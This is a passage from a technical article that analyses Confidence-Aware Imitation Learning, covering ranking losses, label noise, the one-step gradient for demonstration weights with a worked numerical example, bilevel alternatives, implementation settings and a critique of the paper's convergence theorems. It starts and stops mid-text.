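The best constant reward is $k/2$, which still gives a loss of $k^2/2$, so $L_k$ penalizes any constant reward. They prove a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the expert, and the bound loosens in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ as $k$ shrinks. In practice, intermediate values of $k$ also worked well, which they attribute to the difficulty of training a policy on very large rewards. The drawback for mixed-quality data is that $L_k$ sets a target for every step instead of comparing trajectory totals, so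 a good grasp gets a target of 0 if the trajectory later ends in a collision.

### Discounting and unequal lengths

Zhang and colleagues discount both the true and the induced return, which can give the outcome of a long task almost no weight. With the common $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at step 1,000 is multiplied by 0.00004, so the robot arm's penalty of 2,000 for hitting the obstacle would count as less than 0.1. A person who ranks videos is unlikely to judge them this way. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies on people's comparisons of short video clips without discounting, in effect assuming that the viewer does not care when in the clip something happens. The induced return should use the same discounting as the ranking, which means the task's $\gamma$ if the order comes from computed returns and usually none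 if it comes from people.

Trajectories of different lengths are harder to compare, because a longer one can have a larger total reward just by having more steps. Averaging the reward per step removes this effect, but it also removes useful information in the robot-arm task, where a shorter path is better because it collects fewer penalties.

T-REX compares clips of equal length. On most of the Atari games, the clip from the better trajectory also starts no earlier than the clip from the worse one, so T-REX never compares the beginning of a good game with the end of a bad one. Each clip takes the rank of its source, so the good grasp before a collision would again count as bad. Short clips also failed completely on the racing game Enduro, so Brown and colleagues had to use whole trajectories with some frames removed.

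Sikchi and colleagues make the lengths equal by adding an absorbing state, an artificial final state that repeats until the time limit. The learned reward function can then assign a value to having finished. This suits CAIL's robot arm, where both success and collision end the trajectory early, so length alone doesn't show which one happened. The absorbing state must record how the episode ended, or success and failure would get the same reward for the remaining steps. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, because the moment when an episode stops can reveal how well it went.

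### Ties and mistakes in the ranking

CAIL's label is 1 only if the first trajectory has a strictly higher true return, so two equally good trajectories get the label −1. The loss then penalizes a higher induced return for the first trajectory, although the order is arbitrary. This hardly matters when returns are continuous. But if the only available judgment is success or failure, and five of ten trajectories succeed, 20 of the 45 pairs are ties with arbitrary labels.

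The simplest fix is to skip those pairs. Christiano and colleagues instead kept pairs of clips that annotators called equally good and dropped only those that annotators said they could not compare. They recorded each tie as half a preference in each direction, which makes the Bradley-Terry loss lowest when the two returns are equal. Averaging CAIL's loss over both labels would have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues point out a harder case, in which two demonstrators are equally good overall but specialize in different tasks. A ranking between them contains no information, even though the learner could learn from both.

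Mistaken labels are more damaging, and the zero-margin loss handles them badly. Suppose annotators compare the same two trajectories many times and a share $p$ of the labels, less than half, is wrong. The average loss is lowest at the following gaps:

- CAIL's loss: $z = \epsilon(1-2p)$
- Bradley-Terry: $z = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$
- Hinge with margin $m$: $z = m$

With 15 percent of labels wrong, Bradley-Terry separates the two trajectories by 1.73 and the hinge loss separates them by its full margin. CAIL's loss separates them by only 0.000007, which is effectively a tie. Even one wrong label in a hundred produces this near-tie, because any gap wider than $\epsilon$ increases the loss on the wrong labels without reducing it on the right ones. CAIL's ranking contains each pair only once, so labels cannot contradict each other this directly. But the discriminator treats similar state-action pairs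 alike, so a mistake that places two nearly identical detours on opposite sides of a third trajectory creates much the same conflict. Zhang and colleagues took their rankings from the true return, so their experiments did not test the effect of ranking mistakes.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX with errors in the ranking. On a simulated one-legged robot, they swapped neighboring trajectories, and performance held up until about 15 percent of the pairs were wrong. These are mild errors, since neighbors in a ranking tend to be of similar quality. With the crowd workers' much noisier labels, T-REX still beat the demonstrator on five of the eight Atari games, compared with seven when the ranking was correct.

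Christiano and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted probability of any answer therefore never falls below 5 percent, so the loss on a single label is at most $-\log 0.05 \approx 3$. Under CAIL's loss, a wrong label on two widely separated trajectories adds a loss equal to the gap between them, which may be in the tens. For rankings made by people, a Bradley-Terry loss with the random-answer correction is the safer choice.

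### Should the ranked trajectories also be training data?

In CAIL, the learner also imitates the ranked trajectories. This avoids collecting separate data and suits a setting in which someone ranks a few items from an existing collection. However, the test is then no longer independent of the training, so the optimizer can memorize the ranking through the weights of the ten ranked trajectories and learn nothing about the other 190. The image-classification work that used the same construction kept its trusted examples separate from the training set.

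Removing the ten ranked trajectories from the 200 demonstrations would lose 5 percent of the data. The optimizer could then reduce the outer loss only by changing the weights of other demonstrations, which is what the method is supposed to do. If the ranked trajectories include the only good ones, removing them would leave no good demonstrations to imitate, so it is better to keep them and set aside a few other ranked trajectories as a check. The check should use whole trajectories instead of single comparisons, because if the loss already includes "A is better than B" and "B is better than C", a held-out comparison of A with C tests almost nothing.

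### Ranking the policy's own behavior

The outer loss could instead use rankings of the current policy's behavior. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual loop: run the policy, ask an annotator to compare pieces of its trajectories, fit the reward to all the answers so far, train the policy on that reward, and repeat. This checks the reward in the states the policy visits.

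Christiano and colleagues found that these later comparisons matter, because a reward learned only from comparisons made at the start of training captured just part of the task. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. T-REX also collects its rankings in advance but usually does well, probably because its ranked trajectories came from many stages of another policy's training and covered a wide range of skill, while the early comparisons covered only unskilled behavior. CAIL's Reacher and Ant demonstrations come from five policies ranging from very poor to optimal, so a fixed set of rankings is more trustworthy there than it would be if the demonstrations were all similar and mediocre.

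The drawback is the human time required. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The clips lasted one or two seconds and each answer took three to five seconds on average, so annotation took between half an hour and five hours per task. CAIL's ten ranked trajectories provide 45 comparisons, and the annotator finishes before training starts. Comparing complete robot-arm trajectories of up to 2,000 steps would also take longer than comparing short clips.

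Fresh rankings are also difficult to differentiate. CAIL has to compute how a small change in a weight affects the outer loss. For a score based on the policy's behavior, this would mean differentiating through the discriminator, then a policy update, and then a new run in the environment. A real robot's motion can't be differentiated directly, so the program would have to estimate the derivative from many random runs. The annotator's answer doesn't provide a useful derivative either, since a tiny change in behavior usually leaves it the same. Sikchi and colleagues face a related problem when they treat the reward as the outer variable and the policy as the inner one. They use a first-order approximation that omits the derivative of the policy's response.

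Two recent methods avoid new runs by applying preferences directly to the policy. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the induced return in the Bradley-Terry formula with the trajectory's log-likelihood under the policy, $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$, multiplied by a constant. The loss falls when the policy becomes more likely to take the actions in the better trajectory. It is differentiable and depends on the policy, but only in recorded states, so it does not measure whether the robot drifts into new ones. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, has people compare two trajectories from the policy and assumes that each step of the preferred one is likely to be better than the corresponding step of the other. That assumption is doubtful for trajectories that are good in some parts and bad in others.

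A practical compromise is to keep CAIL's outer loss and occasionally add a few newly ranked policy runs to the ranking set. The program treats these runs as fixed recordings, so the derivative still passes only through the reward. Sikchi and colleagues get similar comparisons without human labels by always ranking the current policy below the expert. This shortcut is unsafe when the demonstrations vary in quality, because the policy may already be better than the trajectory it is compared with, so a person has to check which is better.

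## Updating the weights: the gradient through one training step

The outer loss depends on the discriminator's parameters but does not contain the weights. CAIL links the loss to the weights with a pseudo-update, a trial training step of the discriminator on the weighted demonstrations. The parameters after this step depend on the weights, so CAIL can evaluate the outer loss at those parameters and use the chain rule to compute the loss's derivative with respect to each weight. It then discards the trial step.

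### One iteration in order

Let $\theta$ be the discriminator's parameters, $\mu$ their learning rate and $\alpha$ the learning rate of the weights. The program first runs the current policy to collect fresh state-action pairs and draws a batch of demonstrated pairs. It then takes five steps:

1. Take a trial step with the current weights, $\theta' = \theta - \mu\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{in}(\theta,\beta)$.
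2. Compute the induced returns of the ranked trajectories with $\theta'$, evaluate the outer loss, and differentiate it with respect to each weight in the batch. This derivative is the confidence gradient.
3. Change the weights, $\beta \leftarrow \beta - \alpha\nabla_\beta \mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta')$.
4. Go back to the original $\theta$ and take the real step with the new weights, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{in}(\theta,\beta)$.
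5. Update the policy by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$ from the updated discriminator.

Zhang and colleagues write the parameter updates for a single vector that contains the parameters of both the discriminator and the policy. Only the discriminator needs a pseudo-update, because the policy's loss does not contain the confidence weights.

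In PyTorch and similar libraries, the pseudo-update has to stay in the recorded computation. If the program copies the values of $\theta'$ into the network in the usual way, the library treats them as constants and the weights get no gradient.

CAIL keeps its weights from one iteration to the next. In image classification, Ren and colleagues instead start every batch with weights of zero, take one gradient step, set negative weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Persistent weights can average out the noise of single batches, but they also become outdated, because the discriminator and policy keep changing after a weight's last update. The dataset for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 200,000 interaction steps, so with batches of 2,000 each weight would change about once in 100 iterations.

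### The confidence gradient

For a batch of $n$ demonstrated pairs, the discriminator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{in}(\theta,\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n \beta_k\,\ell_k(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta),$$

where $\ell_k = -\log D(s_k,a_k)$ is the imitation loss on pair $k$ and $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the term for the policy's own behavior. Let $g_k = \nabla\ell_k(\theta)/n$ be the gradient of pair $k$'s share of the loss. Only one term of the pseudo-update contains $\beta_k$, so

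$$\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\beta_k} = -\mu\,g_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta')}{\partial\beta_k} = -\mu\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta')^{\top} g_k.$$

The confidence gradient for pair $k$ is therefore $-\mu$ times the inner product of the outer-loss gradient and the pair's imitation-loss gradient. If the inner product is positive, a small step that reduces the imitation loss on pair $k$ also reduces the outer loss. The confidence gradient is then negative, so the update raises the pair's weight. An unranked demonstration thus gains weight when training on it moves the reward toward the known ranking, and loses weight in the opposite case.

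The weights of the 190 unranked demonstrations change only because different pairs share the discriminator's parameters. If each pair had its own parameter, the inner product between a ranked pair and any other pair would be zero, and so would the update to those weights. Ren and colleagues work out the inner product for a layered network. Each layer contributes the similarity of the two examples' inputs to that layer, multiplied by the similarity of their loss gradients at its output. If the discriminator's hidden layers respond to an irrelevant feature, such as the arm's speed, a demonstration can therefore gain weight because it resembles a good one in that feature.

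The number of weights in a batch hardly affects the compute needed for this calculation, although Zhang and colleagues, who call it a gradient of a gradient, argue that it needs little compute because a batch contains only thousands of weights. The loss is linear in the weights, so the formula contains no second derivative with respect to $\theta$. The inner product is the rate at which a pair's loss changes as the parameters move along $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta')$. A program can estimate this rate for every pair in the batch by evaluating the losses at two nearby parameter settings, which is also a good way to test an implementation that uses automatic differentiation. The ranking set may need more compute than the batch, because ten ranked robot-arm trajectories can contain 20,000 state-action pairs, and the discriminator has to process all of them at every iteration.

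### A worked example

Suppose each demonstration is a single state-action pair with two features, $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The discriminator's logit, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, is $\theta\cdot x$, which is also the induced reward. Training starts at $\theta = (0,0)$ with all weights equal to 1, and the policy's average features are $(0.5, 0.5)$. The annotator has ranked the first of five demonstrations above the second and has not ranked the others. The outer loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for this pair, $\log(1+e^{-z})$. The learning rates are $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 100$.

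At $\theta = 0$ the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so $\nabla\ell_k = -x_k/2$ and $g_k = -x_k/10$. The demonstrations' average features are $(0.5, 0.54)$, slightly higher than the policy's in the second feature. The pseudo-update therefore moves $\theta$ to $(0, 0.002)$, which gives the second demonstration a higher reward than the first, contrary to the ranking. To first order, the outer-loss gradient is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The confidence gradient is

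$$-0.1 \times \frac{x_1 - x_2}{20} = -0.005\,(x_1-x_2),$$

and each weight changes by $0.5\,(x_1-x_2)$.

| Demonstration | Features | Confidence gradient | Weight change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ranked higher | (1, 0) | −0.0050 | +0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2, ranked lower | (0, 1) | 0.0050 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3, unranked | (0.8, 0.3) | −0.0025 | +0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4, unranked | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.0035 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
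| 5, unranked | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The third demonstration resembles the better-ranked one and gains weight, while the fourth resembles the worse-ranked one and loses weight. Training on the fifth raises the rewards of both ranked demonstrations equally, so it does not affect their order. The real update with the new weights moves $\theta$ to about $(0.006, -0.005)$. The first demonstration now has the higher reward, by about 0.012. With the old weights, the same step would have left its reward 0.002 lower than the other's.

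The weights of the two ranked demonstrations change the most, because each demonstration is most similar to itself. If these two demonstrations were not in the training data, only the third and fourth weights would change.

Under CAIL's own outer loss, the slope at a gap of −0.002 is −1 instead of about −0.5, so every weight changes by twice as much and the new weights are 2, 0, 1.5, 0.3 and 1. The real update then puts the pair in the right order by more than $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. The loss falls to zero, and the weights stop changing unless later training reverses the order. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gap, and by the third step it makes the second weight negative. Learning $b = \log\beta$ instead keeps the weights positive. With the same learning rate, the first step multiplies the second weight by $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$.

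The new weights average 0.98, so the program has to normalize them, dividing each by 0.98 to restore the mean of 1. If it normalizes the weights inside the loss and differentiates through that division, it also subtracts the average change, −0.02, from every change. The third weight then rises by 0.27, the fourth falls by 0.33 and the fifth rises by 0.02. In its appendix, *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* puts the normalization inside the discriminator's loss but does not specify whether the gradient passes through it. Differentiating through it is the better choice, because a change that raises all the weights equally has no effect after normalization.

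### The nested version and the one-step shortcut

Zhang and colleagues first describe a nested version of CAIL. It repeats the pseudo-update until $\theta'$ converges, takes one weight step, and then repeats the real update until $\theta$ converges. If each convergence takes 1,000 steps, each weight step requires 2,000 training steps instead of two. Training takes even longer if the policy also has to converge, because each policy update needs new runs of the robot or the simulator. Zhang and colleagues therefore make only one pseudo-update and one real update per weight step.

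Because the shortcut does not restart the learner, the discriminator keeps its parameters between iterations and continues to train while the weights change. If the weights change slowly enough, the discriminator stays close to the solution for the current weights, and the sequence of single steps behaves much like the nested version. The program still updates the weights when they change quickly, but it does so using a discriminator that is not yet close to that solution.

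Even with slow weights, the one-step gradient differs from the gradient for a fully trained discriminator. The worked example is small enough to compute both, assuming that every state-action pair the policy produces has features $(0.5, 0.5)$. The confidence gradients for the three unranked demonstrations are about −0.45, 0.53 and −0.02 after full training, compared with −0.0025, 0.0035 and 0 after one step. For the third and fourth demonstrations, the signs match, but the gradients after full training are 150 to 180 times as large. An $\alpha$ tuned for one method would therefore be badly wrong for the other. The signs can differ for borderline demonstrations, such as one with features $(0.50, 0.51)$, which would lose weight under the one-step gradient and gain weight under the gradient after full training.

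### What one step leaves out

The pseudo-update holds the policy fixed, but the real policy will respond to the new reward. In the example, the weight step shifts the demonstrations' average features to about $(0.64, 0.40)$. If the policy then learns to produce the same average, the best discriminator is again $\theta = 0$, where the first and second demonstrations are tied, so the outer loss goes back up. The next confidence gradient pushes the weights further in the same direction, and the cycle repeats. AIRL's structured discriminator is less prone to this. With an unstructured one, a warning sign is that the weights drift toward extreme values while the policy's behavior no longer improves.

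A single step also ignores effects that take longer to appear. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this problem for learning rates, using a simple 1,000-dimensional loss with steep and shallow directions and noisy gradients. Choosing the learning rate and momentum at each step to minimize the loss one step ahead gave a final expected loss of 63.86. The best constant settings gave 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss after 250 steps gave 4.25. Lowering the learning rate damps the noise in the steep directions, which reduces the loss at once, but it also almost stops progress in the shallow directions, where most of the long-term improvement lies.

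Wu, Ren and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when they removed the noise. They also proved that, for training without momentum, it disappears when all directions are equally steep and equally noisy. Neural network training rarely meets either condition. On handwritten digits, they tuned how fast the learning rate should decay, using either the next 100 or the next 20,000 steps as the objective. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the 100-step schedule as with the 20,000-step one. A look-ahead of 100 steps is far longer than CAIL's, but it was still much too short for this purpose. Using the same small batch for the whole look-ahead removed the noise but caused the opposite problem, with learning rates so large that training became unstable.

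These experiments tuned learning rates, so how far the result carries over to demonstration weights is uncertain, though the overall scale of the weights acts much like a learning rate for the demonstrations. Ren and colleagues cite the bias as a reason to normalize the weights within each batch, and CAIL's normalization over the whole dataset also fixes the overall scale. Normalization still leaves the relative weights open to the bias. A demonstration may help the discriminator learn a distinction that takes hundreds of steps, and the one-step gradient measures only the effect of the first. In the worked example, the direction in parameter space that separates the two ranked demonstrations is shallow, and a change in a weight takes roughly 100 discriminator steps to have half of its final effect on their order. Here the delay mainly changes the size of the gradients. In a larger network,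 some demonstrations will act through steep directions and others through shallow ones, and the one-step gradient will favor those with fast effects.

### Looking further ahead

The simplest extension is to take several pseudo-updates and differentiate through all of them. The usual method, reverse-mode differentiation, works backward from the outer loss and must keep the intermediate parameters of every step in memory. Forward-mode differentiation avoids this storage. Wu, Ren and colleagues could use it because they tuned only two quantities, but CAIL would need a separate derivative of all the discriminator's parameters for each weight, which is impractical with thousands of weights.

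Memory is less of a constraint for CAIL than for large image classifiers. With a batch of 2,000 pairs, storing the outputs of the discriminator's 200 hidden units takes less than two megabytes per step. Even with the policy's data and the intermediate results of differentiation, 100 steps should fit comfortably in the 10 gigabytes that Zhang and colleagues used. Running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and a longer look-ahead is not always more accurate, because a discriminator trained for long against a fixed policy learns to exploit differences that the real policy would soon remove. One could compare the confidence gradients computed with one, ten and 100 pseudo-updates at a few points in training. If the signs mostly agree, the one-step method is probably good enough.

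Implicit differentiation skips the training path and uses only its end point. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, contrast it with unrolling in their review of bilevel methods, and use it to learn a reward function for training predictive models. At a minimum of the inner loss the gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero when a weight changes slightly. That condition determines how the minimum moves. For CAIL's discriminator, with the policy held fixed, it gives

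$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{out}}{\partial\beta_k} = -\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} g_k,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss. The formula has the same form as the one-step gradient, with $H^{-1}$ in place of $\mu$. Dividing by the curvature enlarges the effects that act through shallow directions, which are the ones that a single step underestimates.

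CAIL's discriminator has more than 10,000 parameters, so its Hessian has more than 100 million entries. Programs avoid building the matrix by solving a linear system iteratively, which takes a few gradient computations per round. The larger difficulty is that the formula requires a converged discriminator and an invertible Hessian. In adversarial imitation, the policy keeps changing, so the discriminator has no fixed minimum to reach.

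Including the policy's response makes implicit differentiation harder still. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, study problems in which an outer variable $x$ sets the reward and the inner learner finds the best policy for it. The implicit formula then contains second derivatives of the policy's expected return, which are very expensive to estimate from sampled trajectories. They replace the requirement that the policy be optimal with a penalty for falling short of the optimum:

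$$\min_{x,\pi}\; f(x,\pi) + \frac{1}{w}\big(J(x,\pi^*(x)) - J(x,\pi)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the outer objective, $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^*(x)$ is the best policy for the reward given by $x$, and $w$ is a small number that shrinks during training. The algorithm trains two policies at once, one to maximize the return alone and the other to also take the outer objective into account. Comparing how the reward depends on $x$ along the two policies' trajectories gives the outer gradient without second derivatives.

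Zeng and colleagues update everything in a single loop, with larger steps for the policies than for $x$. All five earlier methods for bilevel reinforcement learning in their comparison use nested loops. The single-loop method requires a second policy with its own environment runs, and its guaranteed convergence rate is slow. If the policy always gets a fixed bonus for randomness, the bound on the number of samples grows as $\epsilon^{-3}$, where $\epsilon$ is the target for the squared outer gradient, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 8. If the bonus fades to zero, so that the method solves the original problem, the bound grows as $\epsilon^{-10}$, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 1,024. These are worst-case guarantees for small, discrete problems. In experiments on a ten-by-ten grid and on training a small language model to write cheerful tweets, the method reached better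 solutions than the alternatives they tested.

The method does not apply to CAIL directly, because CAIL's weights affect the reward only through a discriminator that is itself still training. But the same penalty would work for the discriminator alone. The program would train one discriminator on $\mathcal{L}_{in}$ and a second on $\mathcal{L}_{in} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{out}$, with parameters $\theta^*$ and $\theta_w$. The confidence gradient would then be

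$$\frac{\ell_k(\theta_w) - \ell_k(\theta^*)}{n\,w}.$$

A demonstration gains weight if a discriminator that also fits the ranking has a lower imitation loss on it than one that does not. The inner product has a similar interpretation, but this comparison covers the whole course of training. The formula needs only first derivatives, and using it roughly doubles the computation needed to train the discriminator. A very small $w$ is risky because the formula then divides a small, noisy difference by a number close to zero.

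The one-step gradient is still the sensible choice for a first implementation. It is the only one of these methods that Zhang and colleagues tested in CAIL, and it doesn't assume that the discriminator has converged. If the check above shows that the signs disagree, the easiest upgrade is to unroll the discriminator for about ten steps.

### Settings, run times and code

In CAIL's experiments, the policy network and the critic, a second network that PPO uses to estimate future reward, each have two hidden layers of 64 units with tanh activation. The discriminator has two layers of 100 units with ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Zhang and colleagues train these networks with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, and update the confidence weights with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

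The pseudo-update is a plain gradient step, but the discriminator's Adam step can differ considerably in size and direction. The confidence gradient may then describe a training step that the discriminator never takes. Training the discriminator with plain gradient descent can avoid this, as can applying Adam's current scaling factors to the pseudo-update.

The appendix reports that CAIL works stably on Ant with $\alpha$ between $10^{-3}$ and 100 and $\mu$ between $3\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$. The plot axes are labeled $\log(\alpha)$ and $\log(\mu)$, with marks from −10 to 10 and from −15 to −5. These must be natural logarithms, since in base 10 the whole stable range of $\mu$ would lie off the end of the axis. In natural logarithms, the stable ranges are −6.9 to 4.6 for $\alpha$ and −10.4 to −8.1 for $\mu$, and both fit on the plots.

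The range for $\mu$ spans only a factor of 10, probably because $\mu$ is also the imitation learner's learning rate. The range for $\alpha$ spans a factor of 100,000. Such a wide range could mean that the weights reach good values however fast they change, or that they matter little on Ant, where AIRL without weights already reached 79 percent of CAIL's average return. Repeating the test on Reacher, where the gap between AIRL and CAIL is much larger, would help to distinguish these explanations.

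Neither range will necessarily suit another implementation, because the weight step is proportional to $\alpha\mu$ and to the scale of both losses. CAIL's appendix sums the discriminator's loss over the demonstrated pairs, so a program that averages it over a batch of 2,000 needs an $\alpha$ 2,000 times as large to move the weights equally far. Tuning $\alpha$ is easier if you watch the weights. If they are all still close to 1 after a substantial part of training, $\alpha$ is too small or the ranking has no effect. If many of them reach zero within a few updates, $\alpha$ is too large.

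Zhang and colleagues ran all the experiments on a single Intel Xeon processor. The average times per run were:

| Task | Seconds | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 1,291 | 0.4 |
| Ant | 17,140 | 4.8 |
| Simulated robot arm | 44,731 | 12.4 |
| Real robot arm | 141,699 | 39.4 |

One version of the paper gives the simulated arm's time as 44.731 seconds, but the conference appendix has 44,731, the only plausible figure because the much simpler Reacher took over 20 minutes. Five runs on the real arm take more than eight days, so it is more practical to tune the learning rates in simulation. Zhang and colleagues give no times for AIRL without weights, so we don't know how much time learning the weights adds. The increase is probably less than the threefold one in Ren and colleagues' method, because CAIL adds work only to the discriminator and leaves the environment runs and PPO updates unchanged.

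The code is public. Code Maven's *Stanford-ILIAD*, a directory of the Stanford research group's software, lists the repository, Confidence-Aware-Imitation-Learning, as last updated on October 30, 2021. For anyone reimplementing CAIL, the code would be useful for checking details that the paper does not specify, especially whether the pseudo-update uses Adam and whether the gradient passes through the normalization.

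## Whether the weights converge

Zhang and colleagues prove that CAIL's outer loss never rises from one iteration to the next (Theorem 1) and that its confidence gradient shrinks toward zero over a long run (Theorem 2). Even together, these theorems don't establish that the weights settle at good values, because Theorem 1 assumes most of its conclusion and Theorem 2 would hold even if the weights never changed.

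### When the outer loss is sure to fall

Theorem 1 requires a smooth outer loss. This means that there is a constant $L$ such that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{out}$ by at most $Ld$. Let $\tau$ count the iterations, and let $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in}$ be the inner gradient used in the real update, computed from the old parameters and the new weights. Every update must also satisfy

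$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in}^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_{\tau+1}) \ge C\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in}\|^2$$

for some constant $C$. If the learning rate $\mu$ is at most $2C/L$, then $\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_{\tau+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_\tau)$.

The inequality is an alignment condition. It requires the discriminator's descent direction on the imitation loss to be a descent direction on the outer loss too, by a margin that grows with the inner gradient. Zhang and colleagues allow $C = 0$, but the largest permitted learning rate is then zero, so in practice $C$ has to be positive.

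In the earlier example with five demonstrations, an update with all weights equal to 1 violates the condition. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is −0.71, so training on the unweighted data makes the ranking worse. After one weight step with the Bradley-Terry loss, the cosine is 0.997. CAIL updates its weights to align the gradients in this way, but the theorem doesn't show that it succeeds. The proof never uses the rule for updating the weights, so it would apply equally to AIRL with fixed weights if the gradients stayed aligned.

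The proof has a gap, though an easy one to close. It starts from the smoothness bound at the old parameters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_{\tau+1}) - \mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_\tau) \le -\mu\nabla\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_\tau)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in} + \tfrac{L}{2}\mu^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in}\|^2.$$

The next line has $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_{\tau+1})$ in place of $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_\tau)$, with no justification. The switch matters because the alignment condition concerns only the new parameters. But smoothness also limits how far the loss can lie below its tangent, so the same bound holds with the tangent taken at the new point:

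$$\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_{\tau+1}) - \mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_\tau) \le -\mu\nabla\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_{\tau+1})^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in} + \tfrac{L}{2}\mu^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in}\|^2 \le -\mu\Big(C-\frac{L\mu}{2}\Big)\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in}\|^2.$$

The right side is zero or negative when $\mu \le 2C/L$, so the outer loss cannot rise.

The proof also uses a modified algorithm, which skips any update that would violate the alignment condition. CAIL's stated update rule has no such check, so the theorem covers CAIL only in runs where the condition never fails.

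Adding the check to the code would be a mistake. Once every ranked pair is in the right order by more than $\epsilon$, the gradient of CAIL's loss is zero, and the condition becomes $0 \ge C\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in}\|^2$. No update can satisfy this unless the discriminator has already stopped learning. The check would also reject the update that completes the ranking, because the condition uses the outer gradient after the step. In the five-demonstration example with CAIL's loss, the first real update puts the ranked pair in order, and the check would undo it.

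### How small the steps have to be

The slope of CAIL's ranking loss changes from −1 to 0 as the gap $z$ between two induced returns goes from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so the curvature with respect to $z$ there is $1/(2\epsilon) = 50{,}000$. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* proves in its appendix that the loss is smooth as a function of this gap, but the $L$ in Theorem 1 is defined with respect to the discriminator's parameters.

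For a single ranked pair whose gap depends linearly on $\theta$, the chain rule gives $L = 50{,}000\,\|\nabla_\theta z\|^2$. The slope of the loss is never steeper than 1, so the alignment condition cannot hold with a $C$ larger than $\|\nabla_\theta z\|/\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in}\|$. Putting both into $\mu \le 2C/L$ gives

$$\mu\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{in}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta z\| \le 4\epsilon = 0.00004.$$

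The left side is the most that one update can change the gap. Correcting a gap of 2, like the one between the trajectories with induced returns of 12 and 14, would take at least 50,000 updates.

CAIL's experiments probably took much larger steps than the theorem allows. If $C$ is 1 and $\|\nabla_\theta z\|$ is 10, for example, the learning rate can be at most $4\times10^{-7}$. The stable range on Ant started at $3\times10^{-5}$, although Adam's rescaling makes the comparison rough. With the Bradley-Terry loss, whose curvature is at most 1/4, the same calculation shows that one update can change the gap by up to 8.

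Zhang and colleagues write that typical losses, including the ones in CAIL, meet the smoothness assumption. Strictly speaking, CAIL's discriminator does not, because its ReLU units have kinks where the gradient jumps. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation such as tanh and keeping the parameters within a fixed range would fix this.

### A theorem that holds for frozen weights

Theorem 2 adds the assumptions that the gradients of both losses never exceed a size $\sigma$ and that the mixed derivative $\nabla_\beta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{in}$ never exceeds $\sigma_1$. For a run of $T$ iterations, it sets the learning rate of the weights to $\alpha = C_1/\sqrt{T}$ and that of the discriminator to $\mu = C_2/T$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The conclusion is

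$$\min_{1\le\tau\le T}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\beta\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta_\tau)\|^2\big] \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right),$$

so at some point in the run, the squared confidence gradient is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$.

A gradient near zero usually means that an optimizer has found a flat point, where small changes no longer help. Here there is a simpler explanation. The weights affect the outer loss only through the pseudo-update, so the confidence gradient contains the factor $\mu$. The proof itself includes the bound $\|\nabla_\beta\mathcal{L}_{out}\| \le \mu\sigma\sigma_1$. With the theorem's own choice of $\mu$, this gives

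$$\|\nabla_\beta\mathcal{L}_{out}\|^2 \le \frac{C_2^2\,\sigma^2\sigma_1^2}{T^2}.$$

This bound holds at every iteration and for any weights that satisfy the assumptions, whether learned by CAIL, chosen at random, or held fixed. It also shrinks much faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. The conclusion of Theorem 2 therefore follows from the choice of $\mu$ alone.

The same bound limits how far the weights can travel. One iteration moves them by $\alpha$ times the confidence gradient, which is at most $C_1C_2\sigma\sigma_1/T^{3/2}$. Over the whole run, the total movement is at most

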